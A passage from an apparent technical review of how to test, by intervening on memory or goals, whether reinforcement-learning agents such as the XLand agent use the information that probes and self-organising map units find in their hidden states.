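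It also affects how an analyst should test whether the agent uses a variable. If the difference between the edited and unedited runs shrinks by 5% per step, half of it is gone after 14 steps and 99% after 90. An analyst who edited the memory once and checked the agent's choice of door 100 steps later might wrongly conclude that the agent didn't use the variable. Repeating the edit at every step, as Bush and colleagues did for the short route, prevents this. A large edit may instead push the memory into a different loop, where the edit's effect could persist. Li and colleagues found that different loops accompany different behaviour.

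Another possible test is to transplant a settled memory into an agent that is just starting the same task. If the agent then converged faster, and randomising the dimensions most correlated with behaviour removed this advantage, those dimensions would probably carry something the agent uses. But randomising them could also push the memory outside its normal range, so the analyst would have to randomise an equal number of other dimensions for comparison.

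### Changing the goal in XLand

Stooke and colleagues intervened on the XLand agent's input instead of its memory. They selected 500 test tasks with single-relation goals and extended each episode from 900 steps to 1,350. After the first 450 steps, they gave the agent a different goal and scored it on the remaining 900. The other player did nothing throughout. For comparison, they also ran the agent with its memory reset at the switch, as if a new episode had begun. The agent scored almost exactly the same with or without the reset, even though its goal had never changed mid-episode during training.

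The result makes it unlikely that the LSTM stores the old goal in a way that overrides the new one. This fits the agent's design, which keeps the goal out of the LSTM. But the old goal could still be decodable from traces of what the agent did to pursue it, and the later layers may not use those traces once the goal changes.

The comparison also shows only the net effect of keeping the memory. The agent might waste time on the old goal, but it might also remember where it saw the objects it now needs. Equal scores could mean that neither effect is large or that the two cancel out. Brief confusion would barely change the score anyway, because an agent that pursued the old goal for another two seconds would lose only 15 of 900 steps, or less than 2% of the maximum score.

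The result also doesn't show that the agent can do without memory, because the reset agent can build a new one over the following two minutes. A sharper test would record the agent's path in the first few seconds after the switch. The analyst could give the agent memories from episodes with different old goals, matched on its position and surroundings, and check whether it starts off in different directions.

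### Testing a map unit

No study seems to have used an intervention to test a self-organising map unit or a density-based classifier. The studies above edited probe directions, channels or whole hidden states, or replaced the memory with learned codes. Stooke and colleagues' single-unit results therefore remain correlational.

Such a test is possible. If a unit's activity is the distance from the hidden state $h$ to the prototype $m$, the smallest edit that changes this distance to $a$ is

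$$h' = m + \frac{a}{\lVert h - m\rVert}\,(h - m)$$

Suppose the density curves label distances from the prototype around 2 "rewarding" and those around 4 "not rewarding". The edit moves a state from distance 4 to distance 2 by halving each coordinate's difference from the prototype. If the agent uses this information, it should then stop searching and stay where it is, and its value estimate should rise. A control would move the state equally far in random directions.

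The edit depends on which module the map describes. The GOAT module recomputes its output at every step, so an edit there has to be repeated. An LSTM carries forward both a hidden state $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$, and the analyst would have to replace both, although Stooke and colleagues' map leaves out the cell state. If the analyst replaced only $h_t$ with a prototype, the agent might keep playing well because $c_t$ still held everything it needed, and the analyst would wrongly credit the map.

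A prototype can itself be an abnormal state. If hidden states run around a circle of radius 1 and two clusters divide it in half, each prototype is the average of its half and lies about 0.64 from the centre, at a point the agent never reaches. The analyst can avoid this by using the recorded hidden state closest to each prototype, together with its cell state. The analyst could then repeat the replacement with maps of 10, 100 and 900 units and plot the agent's score against the number of units to find how much detail the agent needs from its memory.
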